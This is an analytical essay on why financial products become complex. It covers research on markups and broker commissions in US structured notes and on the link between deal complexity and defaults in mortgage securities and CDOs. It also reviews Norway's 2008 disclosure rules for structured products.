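*Structured retail products* (2018), an article by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, cites both the work on catering and the Swedish finding that structured products can bring households into the stock market.

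More recent sales are a partial test of the idea that savers buy these products to escape low interest rates. The French regulators' 2025 survey found that sales to non-professional clients nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, just as euro-area interest rates rose steeply. Higher rates make a guarantee cheaper to provide, so banks could offer better terms, which may be enough to explain the boom. The rise in sales doesn't refute the catering theory, which concerns the design of products more than the quantity sold. But the estimates for 2002 to 2010 imply about 0.13 fewer features per product for each percentage point increase in interest rates. If low rates were the main reason for the extra features, French products should have been noticeably simpler in 2023 than in 2021.

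## Structured notes sold to American investors

American data offer some evidence, which the European markups don't, of whether savers would have bought something else if they had been able to compare products. Banks that sell structured notes to the American public must file the terms and the broker's commission with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Many notes also follow a single share whose options trade on an exchange, so an outsider can price them fairly easily. Sometimes the outsider can show that another available investment would have been better for the buyer in every possible outcome.

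### The option inside the note

*Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014) describes a reverse convertible, a common type of note, that JPMorgan Chase issued on 30 June 2008. It was tied to Microsoft shares, which then stood at $28.35. For every $1,000 invested, the buyer received a 9 per cent coupon, paid as $7.50 a month for a year. The buyer also got the $1,000 back if Microsoft never closed below $22.68, which was 20 per cent under the starting price. If it closed below that barrier even once, the buyer got 35.27 Microsoft shares instead of the $1,000, with their value capped at $1,000.

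If Microsoft's share price crossed the barrier and ended the year at $20, the investor's shares would be worth $705, and she would have $795 including the coupons. If the price ended at $50, she would have at most $1,090.

A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it insures its owner against a fall. The buyer of this note has in effect sold JPMorgan a put, because she may have to accept Microsoft shares at $28.35 each when they are worth $20. The put takes effect only if the share price crosses the barrier. Part of her coupon is interest on the money she has lent the bank, and the rest is the premium for the put.

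The buyer of a structured note may well not know that she has also sold something. In a comment on *Regulatory Notice 22-08* that attaches her study *Engineering lemons*, Vokata (2022) reports that issuers often describe the possible loss as delivery of the shares. American regulators found that some buyers did not understand the terms.

An autocallable note includes a clause that ends it early if the share price is above a set level on a given date. Fixeo, sold in France, had such a clause.

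### Where the markup hides

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $140 or $60 in a year, while deposits pay no interest. A bank sells a one-year note for $1,000, with a barrier at $80 and a 15 per cent coupon. If the share rises, the buyer gets $1,150. If it falls, she gets ten shares worth $600 plus the $150 coupon, a total of $750.

On the day of issue, the bank can buy holdings that will pay exactly what it owes in both cases.

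| Holding | Cost today | Value if the share rises | Value if the share falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five shares | $500 | $700 | $300 |
| Cash towards repayment | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Cash for the coupon | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Total | $950 | $1,150 | $750 |

The buyer sold the bank a put worth $200 and received $150 for it. The remaining $50 is the markup, which the bank can split with the broker whatever happens to the share price. A coupon of 20 per cent would have left no markup, but the buyer sees only that the note pays 15 per cent when deposits pay nothing.

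A risky note can also have a lower expected return than a safe deposit. If the share has a 60 per cent chance of rising, its expected return is 8 per cent, but the note pays $990 on average, a loss of 1 per cent. The buyer bears the risk of five shares and pays a markup of $50, which is more than the $40 the shares gain on average.

### Earning less than a deposit

In *The dark side of financial innovation*, Henderson and Pearson (2011) priced 64 issues of one popular note and found that buyers paid, on average, almost 8 per cent more than fair value. Their 2009 working paper of the same title identifies the notes as SPARQS, of which Morgan Stanley sold about $2.2 billion between 2001 and 2005.

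A SPARQS typically cost the same as one share or half a share of a company, paid a high coupon, and turned into that share or half share after about a year. In return for the coupon, Morgan Stanley could buy the note back after about six months at a price that capped the holder's return. On a note linked to National Semiconductor, the cap was 20.5 per cent a year. The buyer therefore bore almost all of any fall in the share price and had sold the bank any gain above the cap.

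An estimate of fair value depends on the pricing model, but these notes traded on an exchange, so their returns allowed a second test. Over their first 140 trading days, the notes earned 4.9 per cent less than a mix of the same shares and bonds with equal risk. If Henderson and Pearson had simply undervalued the notes, market prices should not have drifted down towards their estimates.

A SPARQS carried roughly the same risk as the whole share market, for which investors might expect to earn 6 to 8 per cent a year above the safe rate. An 8 per cent markup on a note that lasted about a year or less cancelled nearly all of that extra return. By contrast, a patient investor in a mutual fund with a large sales charge has years to recover the cost.

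The drop in expected return depends on which model of share returns is used. The standard model gives an expected return of between 0.8 and 2.6 per cent, compared with an average safe rate of about 2.3 per cent. A model that allows for the weaker record of growth companies gives a negative expected return, and the 2011 article also reports an average slightly below zero. Under either model, buyers took share-market risk for little or no extra return.

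Such an investment can still make sense as insurance if it pays out when the buyer's other investments do badly, but SPARQS tended to fall with the market. Henderson and Pearson also point out that anyone who bought them as a hedge would have had to be sophisticated enough to see how they worked as one, but not sophisticated enough to know that listed options provided the same hedge at a fair price.

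In their abstract, Henderson and Pearson call their findings consistent with firms hiding aspects of a security or adding complexity to exploit uninformed buyers. But Morgan Stanley built all SPARQS in much the same way, so the data can't show whether a simpler note would have had a smaller markup.

### Two identical notes on sale together

In June 2008, JPMorgan issued two notes linked to Microsoft shares on the same day, with the same price, barrier and repayment terms. One paid a coupon of 9 per cent and the other paid 11.25 per cent. The second was the better choice whatever an investor thought of Microsoft and however much risk they wanted, yet buyers put more than ten times as much money into the 9 per cent note.

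JPMorgan paid brokers a commission of 3.09 per cent for selling the worse note and 2.15 per cent for selling the better one. For every $1,000 invested, the buyer of the worse note gave up $22.50 in coupons. The broker gained $9.40 of this and JPMorgan kept the other $13.10.

Egan found other such cases among 3,066 one-year reverse convertibles from 2008 to 2012. Of these, 142 were better or worse versions of another note from the same bank on the same day. The better versions paid 1.6 percentage points more on average, but buyers put 16 per cent more money into the worse ones. Brokers' commissions were 1.12 percentage points higher on the worse versions, a difference equal to about 70 per cent of what buyers lost. The published article, *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019), reports that brokers typically earned twice as much for selling the worse note.

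A failure to shop around would not by itself explain why the worse note outsells the better one. If people came across the two notes equally often, everyone who found the better one would buy it, while some who found the worse one would keep looking, so the better note would sell more. Something must therefore be steering buyers towards the worse note, and Egan argues that it is the broker's commission.

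The bank pays the commission, so its size makes no difference to a buyer who already knows the coupon and the risks. But across all the notes, issues sold about $447,000 more for each extra percentage point of commission and only $129,000 more for each extra point of coupon. The average issue raised $1.64 million. Higher commissions also went with higher sales among the identical notes, although the dollar estimate is smaller and less certain.

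These pairs fit poorly with the theory that banks profit by making prices hard to compare. JPMorgan could have disguised the difference by moving the barrier slightly or choosing another share, but Egan notes that banks often don't do this. Anyone who saw both Microsoft notes could tell at once which was better, so most buyers of the worse one had presumably never seen the other. Complexity may still have contributed indirectly, because a person who can't value a note needs a broker more.

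In Egan's model, brokers choose which note to show each client based on the commission and the client's sophistication. The 2014 draft estimates that aligning brokers' pay with their clients' interests would raise buyers' risk-adjusted returns by 0.8 percentage points a year. Buyers would still have to search, at an average cost of about $207 in time and delay on a $10,000 investment.

### Notes that ordinary options could beat

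Fewer than 5 per cent of the notes Egan studied were identical to another note. Vokata studied a much larger group, 28,383 notes from 2006 to 2015 that she calls yield enhancement products. These combined a high coupon with a put option sold by the investor. On average, a note that cost $1,000 was worth $964.

That markup is large for an investment that may last only months. Weighted by sales, it came to 5.7 per cent a year, more than five times the cost of an equity mutual fund. Part of the markup doesn't depend on how long the note lasts, so the shortest notes cost the most per year. Notes expected to last four months or less cost 11 to 12 per cent a year, while those expected to last more than eight months cost less than 4 per cent.

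The average coupon was 12 per cent a year, but investors lost about 3.5 per cent a year. More than a quarter of the notes paid back less than the buyer had put in. The crash of 2008 accounts for the worst results, but the average note also lost money in 2011, 2014 and 2015, when the share market rose. The notes returned 5.9 per cent a year less than a mix of the underlying share and safe bonds that matched each note's risk. This shortfall is very close to the fee Vokata had estimated from option prices alone, which makes both figures more believable.

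She then checked whether an investor could have done better with ordinary exchange-traded options. One three-month note followed JPMorgan's own shares, with a coupon of 11.5 per cent a year and a barrier 25 per cent below the starting price. An investor who instead lent the money at the safe rate, sold one put and bought another would have earned 26.7 per cent a year and lost less if the shares fell. On $10,000 over three months, the investor would have earned about $670 instead of $290.

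Vokata could imitate about 17,000 of the notes with one or two options. For 43 per cent of them, the imitation was better in every outcome, even after she allowed for the gap between buying and selling prices. Under stricter assumptions about timing, the figure was still nearly 30 per cent. To imitate a note this way, an investor needs to understand what a put pays, but not how to price one.

The test is inconclusive for the other notes, because the imitation usually had a lower coupon but better protection. Some households may also be willing to pay for the convenience of buying one product, but probably not many would knowingly give up 15 percentage points of coupon for it.

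Figures for past performance can also mislead buyers, because sellers often quote the average yearly return. Vokata gives the example of an autocallable note that is equally likely to end after three months with a gain of 10 per cent or after a year with a loss of 20 per cent. The average result is a loss of 5 per cent, but a gain of 10 per cent in three months counts as 40 per cent a year, so the average yearly return is a gain of 10 per cent. Among 7,586 real autocallables, the average yearly return was 5.9 per cent, although the average note lost 0.8 per cent. Vokata mentions Célérier and Vallée among academics who have used averages of this kind, so their figure of 2 per cent a year for European products may be too high.

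### The two numbers buyers see

*Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata, 2024) examines what makes people buy these notes. Term sheets show the coupon and the protection level (how far the share can fall before the buyer loses money), but omit the fees, the expected return and the probability of a loss.

In her example of "headline enhancement", the clause that let the protection lapse before the final day allowed the bank to raise the coupon from 9.5 to 18 per cent and the advertised protection level from 20 to 35 per cent, so both prominent numbers looked better.

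Such clauses accounted for 11 percentage points of the average coupon of 13 per cent. Each extra point of coupon came with about half a point more in yearly fees, but at most a tenth of a point more in expected return before fees.

Vokata compared sales of notes with the same issuer, month, maturity and underlying share to find out whether buyers valued the higher coupons. Buyers would pay 0.35 to 0.6 points in fees for each point that the clauses added to the coupon, so banks were charging about as much as buyers would accept. In her model, a rational investor would pay nothing extra. Buyers behaved as if they noticed only about half the effect of the fine print, and she estimates that this inattention cost them $1.6 billion over ten years.

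The timing of sales supports her interpretation. Banks fix the coupon before a note goes on sale, and they can offer a higher one when options are expensive. Rises in option prices before the coupon was fixed led to higher coupons and higher sales. Later rises, which could no longer change the coupon, had no detectable effect on sales. If buyers had been reacting to news about the share, the later rises should have affected sales too.

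Complexity in these notes seems to hide poor quality behind an attractive number, which fits the catering explanation better than Carlin's model. Fees also rose when banks attached the same clauses to a more volatile share, which let them offer a higher coupon. A count of features like the one used for European products would give the same score to two notes that differ only in the volatility of the share.

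### Advice, access, tax and credit risk

Brokers' pay is the strongest alternative explanation to complexity. In June 2010 Royal Bank of Scotland paid brokers 2.75 per cent to sell a three-month note that could return at most 2.56 per cent in total, according to InvestmentNews' *Paging P.T. Barnum* (2010). Alpha Architect (2023) quotes Vokata's finding that payments to brokers made up nearly half of all fees on yield enhancement products.

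But *Salient Attributes and Household Demand for Security Designs* (Vokata 2023), an earlier draft, finds that the link between enhanced coupons and sales remains after controlling for commissions. The markup is also hard to defend as a fair price for advice. Henderson and Pearson argue that a client whose broker recommends SPARQS would have been better off without the advice, although they can't rule out that the markup pays for good advice about other products.

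Tax treatment doesn't help explain why investors bought the notes. The prospectus for the National Semiconductor note warned that Morgan Stanley's tax counsel could not say how the tax authorities would treat it. Brokers seem to have sold such notes mostly for retirement accounts, where investors already defer their tax.

Most buyers also did not need a note to get access to options. Replicating a note with options required about $6,400 on average, because options come in contracts of 100 shares, while the median investment in a note was $25,000. Vokata finds that listed options would be better even for a buyer who expected a share's price to stay flat and so might reasonably want the payoff of a reverse convertible.

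Credit risk makes the notes worth less, so it can't justify a higher price. A note is an unsecured loan to the bank, and some investors held Lehman Brothers notes when it failed. Allowing for this risk increases Vokata's estimate of the average markup by only 0.14 percentage points. Buyers seem to have noticed the credit risk, perhaps because the news covered Lehman's collapse but not the markup. In Egan's data, notes from banks that the market considered riskier sold less.

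### Sales after the losses

Large losses in 2008 deterred buyers only briefly. According to Vokata, sales of yield enhancement products fell by about 40 per cent in 2009 but recovered to more than 90 per cent of their 2008 level by 2010. Fees fell between 2010 and 2015, but not enough to make the expected return positive.

Buyers may have been slow to learn because most notes seem to work. Mangat's *Driving in reverse* quotes a market source as saying that, in normal markets, about four in five investors in reverse convertibles got their money back in cash. An investor who has collected several high coupons in a row has little reason to suspect that they were too low for the risk.

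Retail sales of all structured products rose from $34 billion in 2009 to $45 billion in 2010, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC blasts B-Ds over sales of reverse convertibles*. Vokata reports that yearly sales of structured notes in the United States exceeded $100 billion by 2021.

Regulators have focused their enforcement on who bought the notes. In 2016 the SEC fined UBS for selling reverse convertibles to unsuitable customers. About 8,700 people had invested nearly $550 million, an average of $63,000 each. The SEC and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, also found that some firms had aggressively marketed structured products to people who were elderly, spoke no English or had modest incomes.

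Royal Bank of Canada's internal guidelines for reverse convertibles called for an income of $100,000, liquid assets of $100,000 and a net worth of $250,000. Until 2009 the bank wrote that a buyer "must" meet these conditions, and after that only that she "should". A buyer who met all of them could still have bought the 9 per cent Microsoft note.

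## Mortgage securities, 1999 to 2007

Royal Bank of Canada's guidelines treated wealth as a sign that a buyer could cope with a complicated note. The institutions that bought most American mortgage-backed securities should have coped far better. They could also see the price, because new securities sold at very close to face value and paid a fixed margin above a standard interest rate. Quality was hard to judge, as in the model by Asriyan and colleagues, because a security's chance of paying in full depended on thousands of home loans and a long set of rules for dividing the borrowers' payments.

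Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, examined whether securities from more complex deals performed worse and whether buyers had demanded a higher yield on them. They studied private-label deals, which carry no guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. Most of the loans in these deals were subprime or only slightly better.

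### How a deal becomes complex

*The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) describes a typical subprime deal in which every $100 of securities is divided into tranches, with $81 rated AAA, the top rating, $11 rated AA, $4 rated A, $3 rated BBB, and the last $1 given a lower rating or none. The borrowers' payments go to the AAA tranche first, and losses reach it last. If the loans lose $10, the bottom three tranches are worthless, the AA tranche loses $2 and the AAA tranche loses nothing. So far, a buyer of the AAA tranche only has to judge whether losses will exceed $19.

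A bank can also divide the loans into groups, each with its own AAA tranche, while the lower tranches depend on all the loans together. It may then add cross-support between the groups. If the first group's AAA tranche is in danger, spare cash from the second group is used to support it, provided the second group's own AAA tranche is safe or already repaid. A buyer of either AAA tranche has to estimate how both groups will perform and in what order their problems will occur.

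The payment rules add further complexity. The loans bring in more interest than the securities pay out, and at first the surplus repays the senior tranches early, which builds a cushion against losses. After a set date, the surplus can go to the owner of the residual claim, who is entitled to whatever is left over. This happens only if the cushion has reached its target and the deal passes tests, called triggers, on how many borrowers have fallen behind and how much the loans have lost.

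By contrast, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securities usually have one loan group, few tranches and a short offering document. Buyers still have to guess how early borrowers will repay, but not whether they will default.

### Measuring the complexity of a deal

Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in a draft of the same article, describe 2,050 deals from 1999 to 2007. They counted the loan groups and tranches in every deal. For the 63 per cent of deals whose prospectus supplement they could get, they also counted its total pages, the pages about the loans and the pages about the payment rules. They used principal components to combine the five counts into an index, the weighted sum that best captures their shared variation. The highest score went to a 2007 deal with 68 tranches, ten loan groups and a supplement of 391 pages. The average deal had 16 tranches, two loan groups and a supplement of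 147 pages.

The average number of tranches per deal rose from 11 in 1999 to 19 in 2006, and the documents lengthened at a similar rate. The number of loan groups hardly changed. Deals also doubled in size, so part of the growth in tranches may come from cutting a larger pool into more pieces, although the comparisons below adjust for size. Ghent and colleagues don't regard the growth as innovation, because Americans were already trading sophisticated mortgage securities in the 1850s.

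Page counts are an ambiguous measure of complexity, since a document might be long because it is candid. Ghent and colleagues reply that greater openness would be unlikely to accompany more defaults. Their reply isn't quite conclusive, because a bank with riskier loans may have more to disclose. The index also gives pages about payment rules only 11 per cent of the weight, the least of its five components, although those rules are probably the hardest part of a deal to follow.

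### More defaults at the same yield

By August 2013, 37 per cent of the AAA securities in the sample had defaulted, as had 80 per cent of those rated AA and about 95 per cent of those rated A or BBB. In the 2016 draft, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a default rate 6.2 percentage points higher among AAA securities, or 17 per cent of the average rate. The figure in the published article is 18 per cent. The link was weak for lower ratings, perhaps because nearly all of those securities defaulted anyway.

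A security counted as defaulted if it lost any principal or had a rating low enough to imply default, so these figures don't distinguish a security that lost 1 per cent of its value from one that lost everything. The published article partly addresses this problem, because it also finds lower returns on securities from more complex deals.

When Ghent and colleagues compared deals from the same underwriter, the estimate for all ratings together fell only from 2.7 to 2.5 points, so the result doesn't depend on careless banks building the more complicated deals. The estimate fell further, to 1.9, when they allowed for borrowers' credit scores and other loan details, which they had for only about half the securities.

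Buyers received no extra yield for the extra risk. AAA securities paid an average of 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above the standard rate. A one standard deviation increase in complexity changed this by less than a tenth of a basis point, with a margin of error of about three quarters of a basis point either way. If all 26 basis points compensated buyers for default risk, a 17 per cent greater risk should have added about four more.

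This comparison uses default rates that nobody knew until after the crash. Before the crash, buyers may have thought that any AAA security was unlikely to default, and that most of the 26-basis-point margin compensated them for something else, such as the difficulty of reselling. Even so, the missing premium would be large enough to detect if about a fifth or more of the margin was compensation for default.

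Buyers considered more than the rating. Among AAA securities, each extra basis point of yield was associated with a default rate 0.7 percentage points higher, so prices reflected some of the differences in risk, but apparently not those associated with complexity.

### What the seller gained

Because weaker securities sold for the same price as better ones, Ghent and colleagues infer that sellers gained, but they did not measure issuers' margins. The retail evidence is more direct, since Célérier and Vallée estimated what each product cost the bank to provide. The equivalent calculation for a mortgage deal would need the price the bank paid for the loans, the value of any claims it kept and its losses on those claims.

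An average deal of $892 million would include about $720 million of AAA securities. As a rough estimate, the missing four basis points would save the issuer nearly $300,000 a year in interest on those securities. But if banks compete to buy loans, some of the saving will go to the lenders who made them, and perhaps to the borrowers.

The residual claim offers a larger potential gain. The surplus interest in an average deal was 4.1 per cent a year, or about $37 million in the first year before losses. Rules that release this money early benefit the residual's owner, who was usually the issuer according to Ghent and colleagues, but reduce the senior tranches' protection against losses. Lower-rated tranches can also benefit from early payments, even if they eventually default.

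Ghent and colleagues cite a press report about Carrington Capital Management, which owned the residual claim on some loans and also collected the borrowers' payments. By adding missed payments to what borrowers owed, it could treat their loans as up to date. This allegedly released millions of dollars to its own tranche instead of the senior one. To allow for this risk, an investor would have had to understand the triggers and guess how the company would apply them.

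The main evidence for this channel is indirect. Among AAA securities, the link between complexity and default fell only from 6.2 to 6.1 percentage points when Ghent and colleagues allowed for how many of the loans ended in foreclosure. It should have weakened more if complexity served only to disguise bad loans, so the explanation must lie mostly in how the deals divided the money. However, the foreclosure rate is a crude measure of losses because it ignores how much the lender recovered on each house, and Ghent and colleagues did not trace the cash to the residual.

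An issuer could also profit from generous rules by selling the residual claim at a higher price. *Design of Financial Securities* (Begley and Purnanandam, 2013) reports that hedge funds and managers of investment pools often bought these claims. Banks also kept some of the securities they created. In 2005, Goldman Sachs created about $65 billion of residential mortgage securities and valued its retained interests in all mortgage securities at $2.9 billion.

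Begley and Purnanandam found that buyers of mortgage securities could infer loan quality from some features of a deal's structure. They studied about 500,000 loans in 196 deals from 2001, 2002 and 2005, and looked at the size of the equity tranche, the slice that bears the first losses. In pools where many borrowers had given no proof of income, deals with a large equity tranche had about a quarter fewer foreclosures than the loans' visible features would predict. Buyers accepted lower yields on securities from these deals than on others with the same credit rating.

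Sellers with good loans could therefore signal the loans' quality, as in Grossman's argument, by creating a larger slice that would take the first losses if the loans were bad. The size of that slice is a single number that is easy to find and compare. The effect of 27 pages of payment rules is much harder to work out, which may be why the same market priced the size of the slice but not the effect of the rules.

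### Shopping for a rating

Most buyers of AAA securities relied on ratings, and complexity can distort ratings even if every rating agency is honest, as Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, agencies make unbiased but imperfect estimates of an asset's quality. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable.

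Suppose a simple security deserves a score of 70, and each of two rating agencies is equally likely to give it 68 or 72. The better score averages 71, so an issuer that shops for the better rating gains one point. If a complex security also deserves 70 but each agency is equally likely to give it 50 or 90, the better score averages 80. With a third agency it would average 85, so in this model more competition between agencies makes the inflation worse.

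An issuer that publishes only its best rating gains when the agencies disagree, and one that understood this would have a reason to add complexity purely to make them disagree. A buyer who knew she was seeing only the best rating could subtract the expected bias, so the added complexity works on buyers who take a published rating at face value. They make the same mistake as the receivers in the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, who were not suspicious enough about what a sender left out.

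The model is hard to test because ratings that an issuer rejects normally stay private. In Ghent and colleagues' sample, agencies publicly disagreed about 39 per cent of AA securities and 44 per cent of A securities, but less than 2 per cent of AAA ones. The default rate was about five percentage points higher for securities on which agencies disagreed. An earlier version of the paper, *Complexity in Structured Finance* (Valkanov and Ghent, 2014), reported that agencies were more lenient towards complex deals. Ratings shopping could explain this, but so could agencies being careless or eager to please. The abstract of the published article omits the finding.

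### Weak loans, large customers and rising house prices

AAA securities from complex deals defaulted at a higher rate than other AAA securities. Ghent and colleagues argue that this rules out the possibility that the complexity was needed to protect the senior tranche, since weaker loans require more layers and triggers. If that were the reason, complex deals would contain worse loans, but their AAA securities would be no more likely to default than others.

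The protection for AAA investors did not work, but a bank could have tried honestly to build it and failed. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) show that modest errors in estimating the risk of the underlying assets can make an AAA security default. Suppose an AAA tranche fails if losses exceed 20 per cent of the pool, and losses follow a bell curve with an average of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of four points. The tranche then fails 0.6 per cent of the time. If the true average is 12 per cent, it fails 2.3 per cent of the time, almost four times as often.

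Errors of this kind probably explain much of why so many AAA securities defaulted, but they explain less well why the complex ones did worse. If the complex securities did worse because their loans turned out worse than expected, controlling for actual foreclosures should have removed more of the difference between them and simpler securities.

Demand from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may also have added useful complexity. The two companies bought large amounts of AAA private-label securities, but usually only those backed by loans below a legal size limit, so banks often created a separate loan group for them. Ghent and colleagues left out securities whose loan groups were labelled as meeting the limit, and their estimate hardly changed. But they kept the other securities from the same deals, so this test removes only part of the two companies' influence.

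Comparing the loan groups is more informative. If banks were tailoring groups to different customers, the groups within a deal should contain different kinds of loans. The table shows the average deviation of a loan group from others in its own deal and from others of the same year.

| | Within a deal | Across deals |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 7.2 points | 20.6 points |
| Loans with little or no documentation | 3.3 points | 17.2 points |
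| Loans under $300,000 | 17.9 points | 19.2 points |

Groups in the same deal differed mainly in the size of their loans, the feature that mattered to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Ghent and colleagues conclude that tailoring can't explain much of the division into groups. That seems too strong, because one large customer with one requirement could account for the second group in a typical deal. Such a customer could not account for the growth in complexity, which came from more tranches and pages while the number of groups stayed about the same.

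The rival explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that few people expected a large fall in house prices. Ghent and colleagues cite evidence that subprime executives did not expect one either. A seller who thinks losses will never reach the AAA tranche does not believe he is hiding anything from its buyers. Ghent and colleagues accept that optimism mattered, and suggest it made buyers less willing to spend money on understanding the deals.

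Shared optimism explains why nobody charged extra for complexity, but by itself it doesn't explain why complex deals later did worse than simple ones from the same year. A bank that expected house prices to keep rising would still have wanted rules that released surplus cash early, so either optimism or self-interest could have led to the same documents.

Ghent and colleagues suggest in their draft that issuers used complexity strategically to raise buyers' search costs, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about underwriters' intentions. In the published abstract, they more cautiously call the results "consistent with complexity obfuscating security quality". Van Order describes how subprime structures became more complex. He reports some evidence, based on when the structures changed, of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the loss.

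### What the arrangers said

Hardie and MacKenzie conducted 104 interviews with 90 people, 37 of whom had arranged, brokered or traded mortgage securities or collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank buys tranches, usually low-rated ones, of many mortgage deals and uses them to back new tranches, most of which receive high ratings. A CDO-squared is made the same way from tranches of CDOs.

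Hardie and MacKenzie argue that complexity grew because borrowers' payments are fixed, so a bank that wanted to create more highly rated securities, with higher yields, from the same loans had to repackage them. They compared the highest-yielding AAA tranche from one deal of each kind, using estimates for the number of loans in the last two.

| | Mortgage security | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
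| Yearly margin on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Underlying loans | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Margin per loan | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

Each round of repackaging raised the yield, but the number of loans a buyer had to understand grew far faster. If buyers of the CDO-squared had spent their whole margin on studying the loans, they would have had seven cents a year for each one.

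Many buyers used a program called Intex, which calculates a security's payments under any assumptions the user chooses. One bank was paying $1.5 million a year for it. A single run took minutes for a mortgage security and hours for a CDO. Estimating a rough price would take about 100,000 runs, but buyers of CDOs typically made a handful. Buyers also had little time, as all the tranches of a new mortgage deal sometimes sold in less than four hours.

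Banks that built CDOs lost heavily on the AAA tranches they kept, even when they also owned mortgage lenders and so should have known about the loans. Late in 2007, regulators told Citigroup to calculate how much capital it needed for its AAA CDOs, and the bank took several months because it had to analyse individual mortgages. A bank that had designed these products to hide their defects would presumably have kept fewer of them, or at least have known what they were worth.

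This is good evidence that the banks as institutions did not understand their own products. It is weaker evidence about the people who arranged the deals, some of whom may have earned their bonuses years before the losses. Those who arranged or sold the products also had an obvious reason to describe complexity as a by-product. Some participants did exploit the complexity. Hardie and MacKenzie mention Goldman Sachs's Abacus deals, in which the hedge fund Paulson & Co. had plenty of time to choose assets to bet against.

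The argument applies to CDOs, which Ghent and colleagues left out of their sample. Hardie and MacKenzie think large investors could afford to analyse an ordinary mortgage security. If so, the cost of analysis doesn't fully explain why buyers of those securities failed to price complexity.

The CDO market may still have harmed AAA buyers. In earlier years, specialists bought the BBB tranches, whose yields were high enough to justify inspecting the records of individual loans. AAA buyers could rely on this scrutiny without paying for it. CDO managers then outbid the specialists, accepting lower yields and less time for checking. Uninformed buyers also depend on informed ones in Varian's model, but for low prices rather than a check on quality. A bank could now sell a deal that no specialist had read, whether or not the bank had anything to hide.

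### Commercial mortgages

Securities backed by mortgages on offices, shops and other commercial property also became more complex, but they fared differently in the crisis. Furfine (2014), in *Complexity and Loan Performance*, studied about 40,000 loans in 334 deals from 2001 to 2007. Over that period, the median loan pool tripled in size and the median number of AAA tranches doubled. Loans in more complex deals performed worse, but neither the price of the securities nor the share of the risk that sellers kept reflected this.

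These results are about the loans, but investors owned the securities. Ghent and colleagues point out that Furfine's main finding is what one would expect if banks used complex structures to protect investors from weak loans. The finding that sellers did not keep more of the risk makes this explanation somewhat less convincing, since keeping more could have reassured buyers. Ghent and colleagues cite Furfine's study as *Complexity as a Means to Distract*, a title that makes a stronger claim about motive than the published one.

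Buyers may also have wanted some of the extra tranches. In slides for *Deal complexity, loan performance, and the pricing of commercial mortgage backed securities*, Furfine (2011) reported that investors paid more for securities from deals with more elaborate tranches, and interpreted the tranching as catering to investors. He gave the example of a 2011 offering in which the underwriters split a $583.5 million class of five-year bonds into three, with average lives of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.1 years, because investors wanted different terms. Such a split is useful to investors, but it would still raise a deal's score on a complexity index that counts tranches.

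In *Financial Reform and the Subsidization of Sophisticated Investors' Ignorance in Securitization Markets*, Brown uses commercial mortgages to argue against blaming complexity at all. He wrote in 2010 that this $800 billion market had seen neither widespread loan defaults nor evidence of fraud, although its products were complicated too. Many of the loans still had years to run at that point, however, and later research found signs of fraud in commercial lending as well, according to McCombs School of Business' *Underwriting Fraud Imperils Commercial Mortgage Bonds*.

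Brown's and Furfine's observations are compatible, because a market can hold up well on average while its more complex deals do worse than its simpler ones. Brown's explanation for the better average, that commercial deals contain far fewer loans than home-loan deals, is plausible. The deals Furfine studied had about 120 loans each, few enough for a buyer to examine one by one, while the home-loan deal that Hardie and MacKenzie analysed had 4,507.

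## Rules meant to stop sellers from adding complexity

Rules that limit complexity or make products easier to compare provide a rough test of the theory. If complexity is profitable because buyers can't compare products, such rules should cost sellers money, and sellers should withdraw products or look for a way around the rules. If buyers wanted the complexity, sellers should be able to keep selling much the same products with clearer labels.

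In Gu and Wenzel's model in *Curbing Obfuscation* (2020), helping consumers to understand products can lead firms to obfuscate more, whereas rules that raise firms' cost of obfuscation always reduce it. But the model gives firms only one way to obfuscate, while a real bank can complicate a product's formula, underlying index, fees or legal form, and a rule usually covers only one or two of these.

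### Norway's restriction of 2008

Norwegian savers had about 50 billion kroner in structured products at banks in mid-2006, and much of the money was borrowed. Kredittilsynet's *Undersøkelse av sammensatte produkter* (2008), a survey of 15 banks by the country's financial regulator, covers 350 products that had matured by the third quarter of 2007. About 40 per cent of them had a zero or negative return before subscription costs of 1 to 4 per cent. The banks also calculated what 218 products would have returned if savers had borrowed 80 per cent of the money, and more than half of these produced no gain or a loss.

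The survey also describes hidden fees, which reduced the money available to buy the derivative. Yet every bank reported that its marketing gave clear information about costs and possible returns.

Kredittilsynet's *Forskrift om endring av forskrift 25. september 2006 nr. 1317 om opplysningsplikt* (2008), in force from 1 March 2008, required sellers to put the price and total costs on the first page of text. They also had to state the expected yearly return after costs, a range that would contain the return with 70 per cent probability, and what a risk-free investment would earn over the same term. Any graph of past returns needed a second line showing returns without the product's restrictions, so that savers could see how much a cap or averaging would have reduced their return.

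Sellers who also arranged a loan had to state how much the product must earn for the customer to get her own money back. Suppose she invests 20,000 kroner of her own, borrows 80,000 at 6 per cent for three years, and pays 3,000 in subscription costs. Interest comes to 14,400, so with the subscription costs the product has to gain 17.4 per cent for her to break even. If it repays only the guaranteed 100,000, she loses 17,400 kroner, even though the bank could call the product capital-protected.

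The finance minister, Kristin Halvorsen, said it would now in practice be "against the law to sell complicated risk products to ordinary customers". Six issuers withdrew their products within two weeks and the market almost stopped, according to SRP's trade-publication article *Profile interview with Frode Hagen Nordea Norway*. Storebrand Bank's *2008 annual report* lists the halt in sales among the main reasons for the bank's weaker results, so the business had presumably been profitable.

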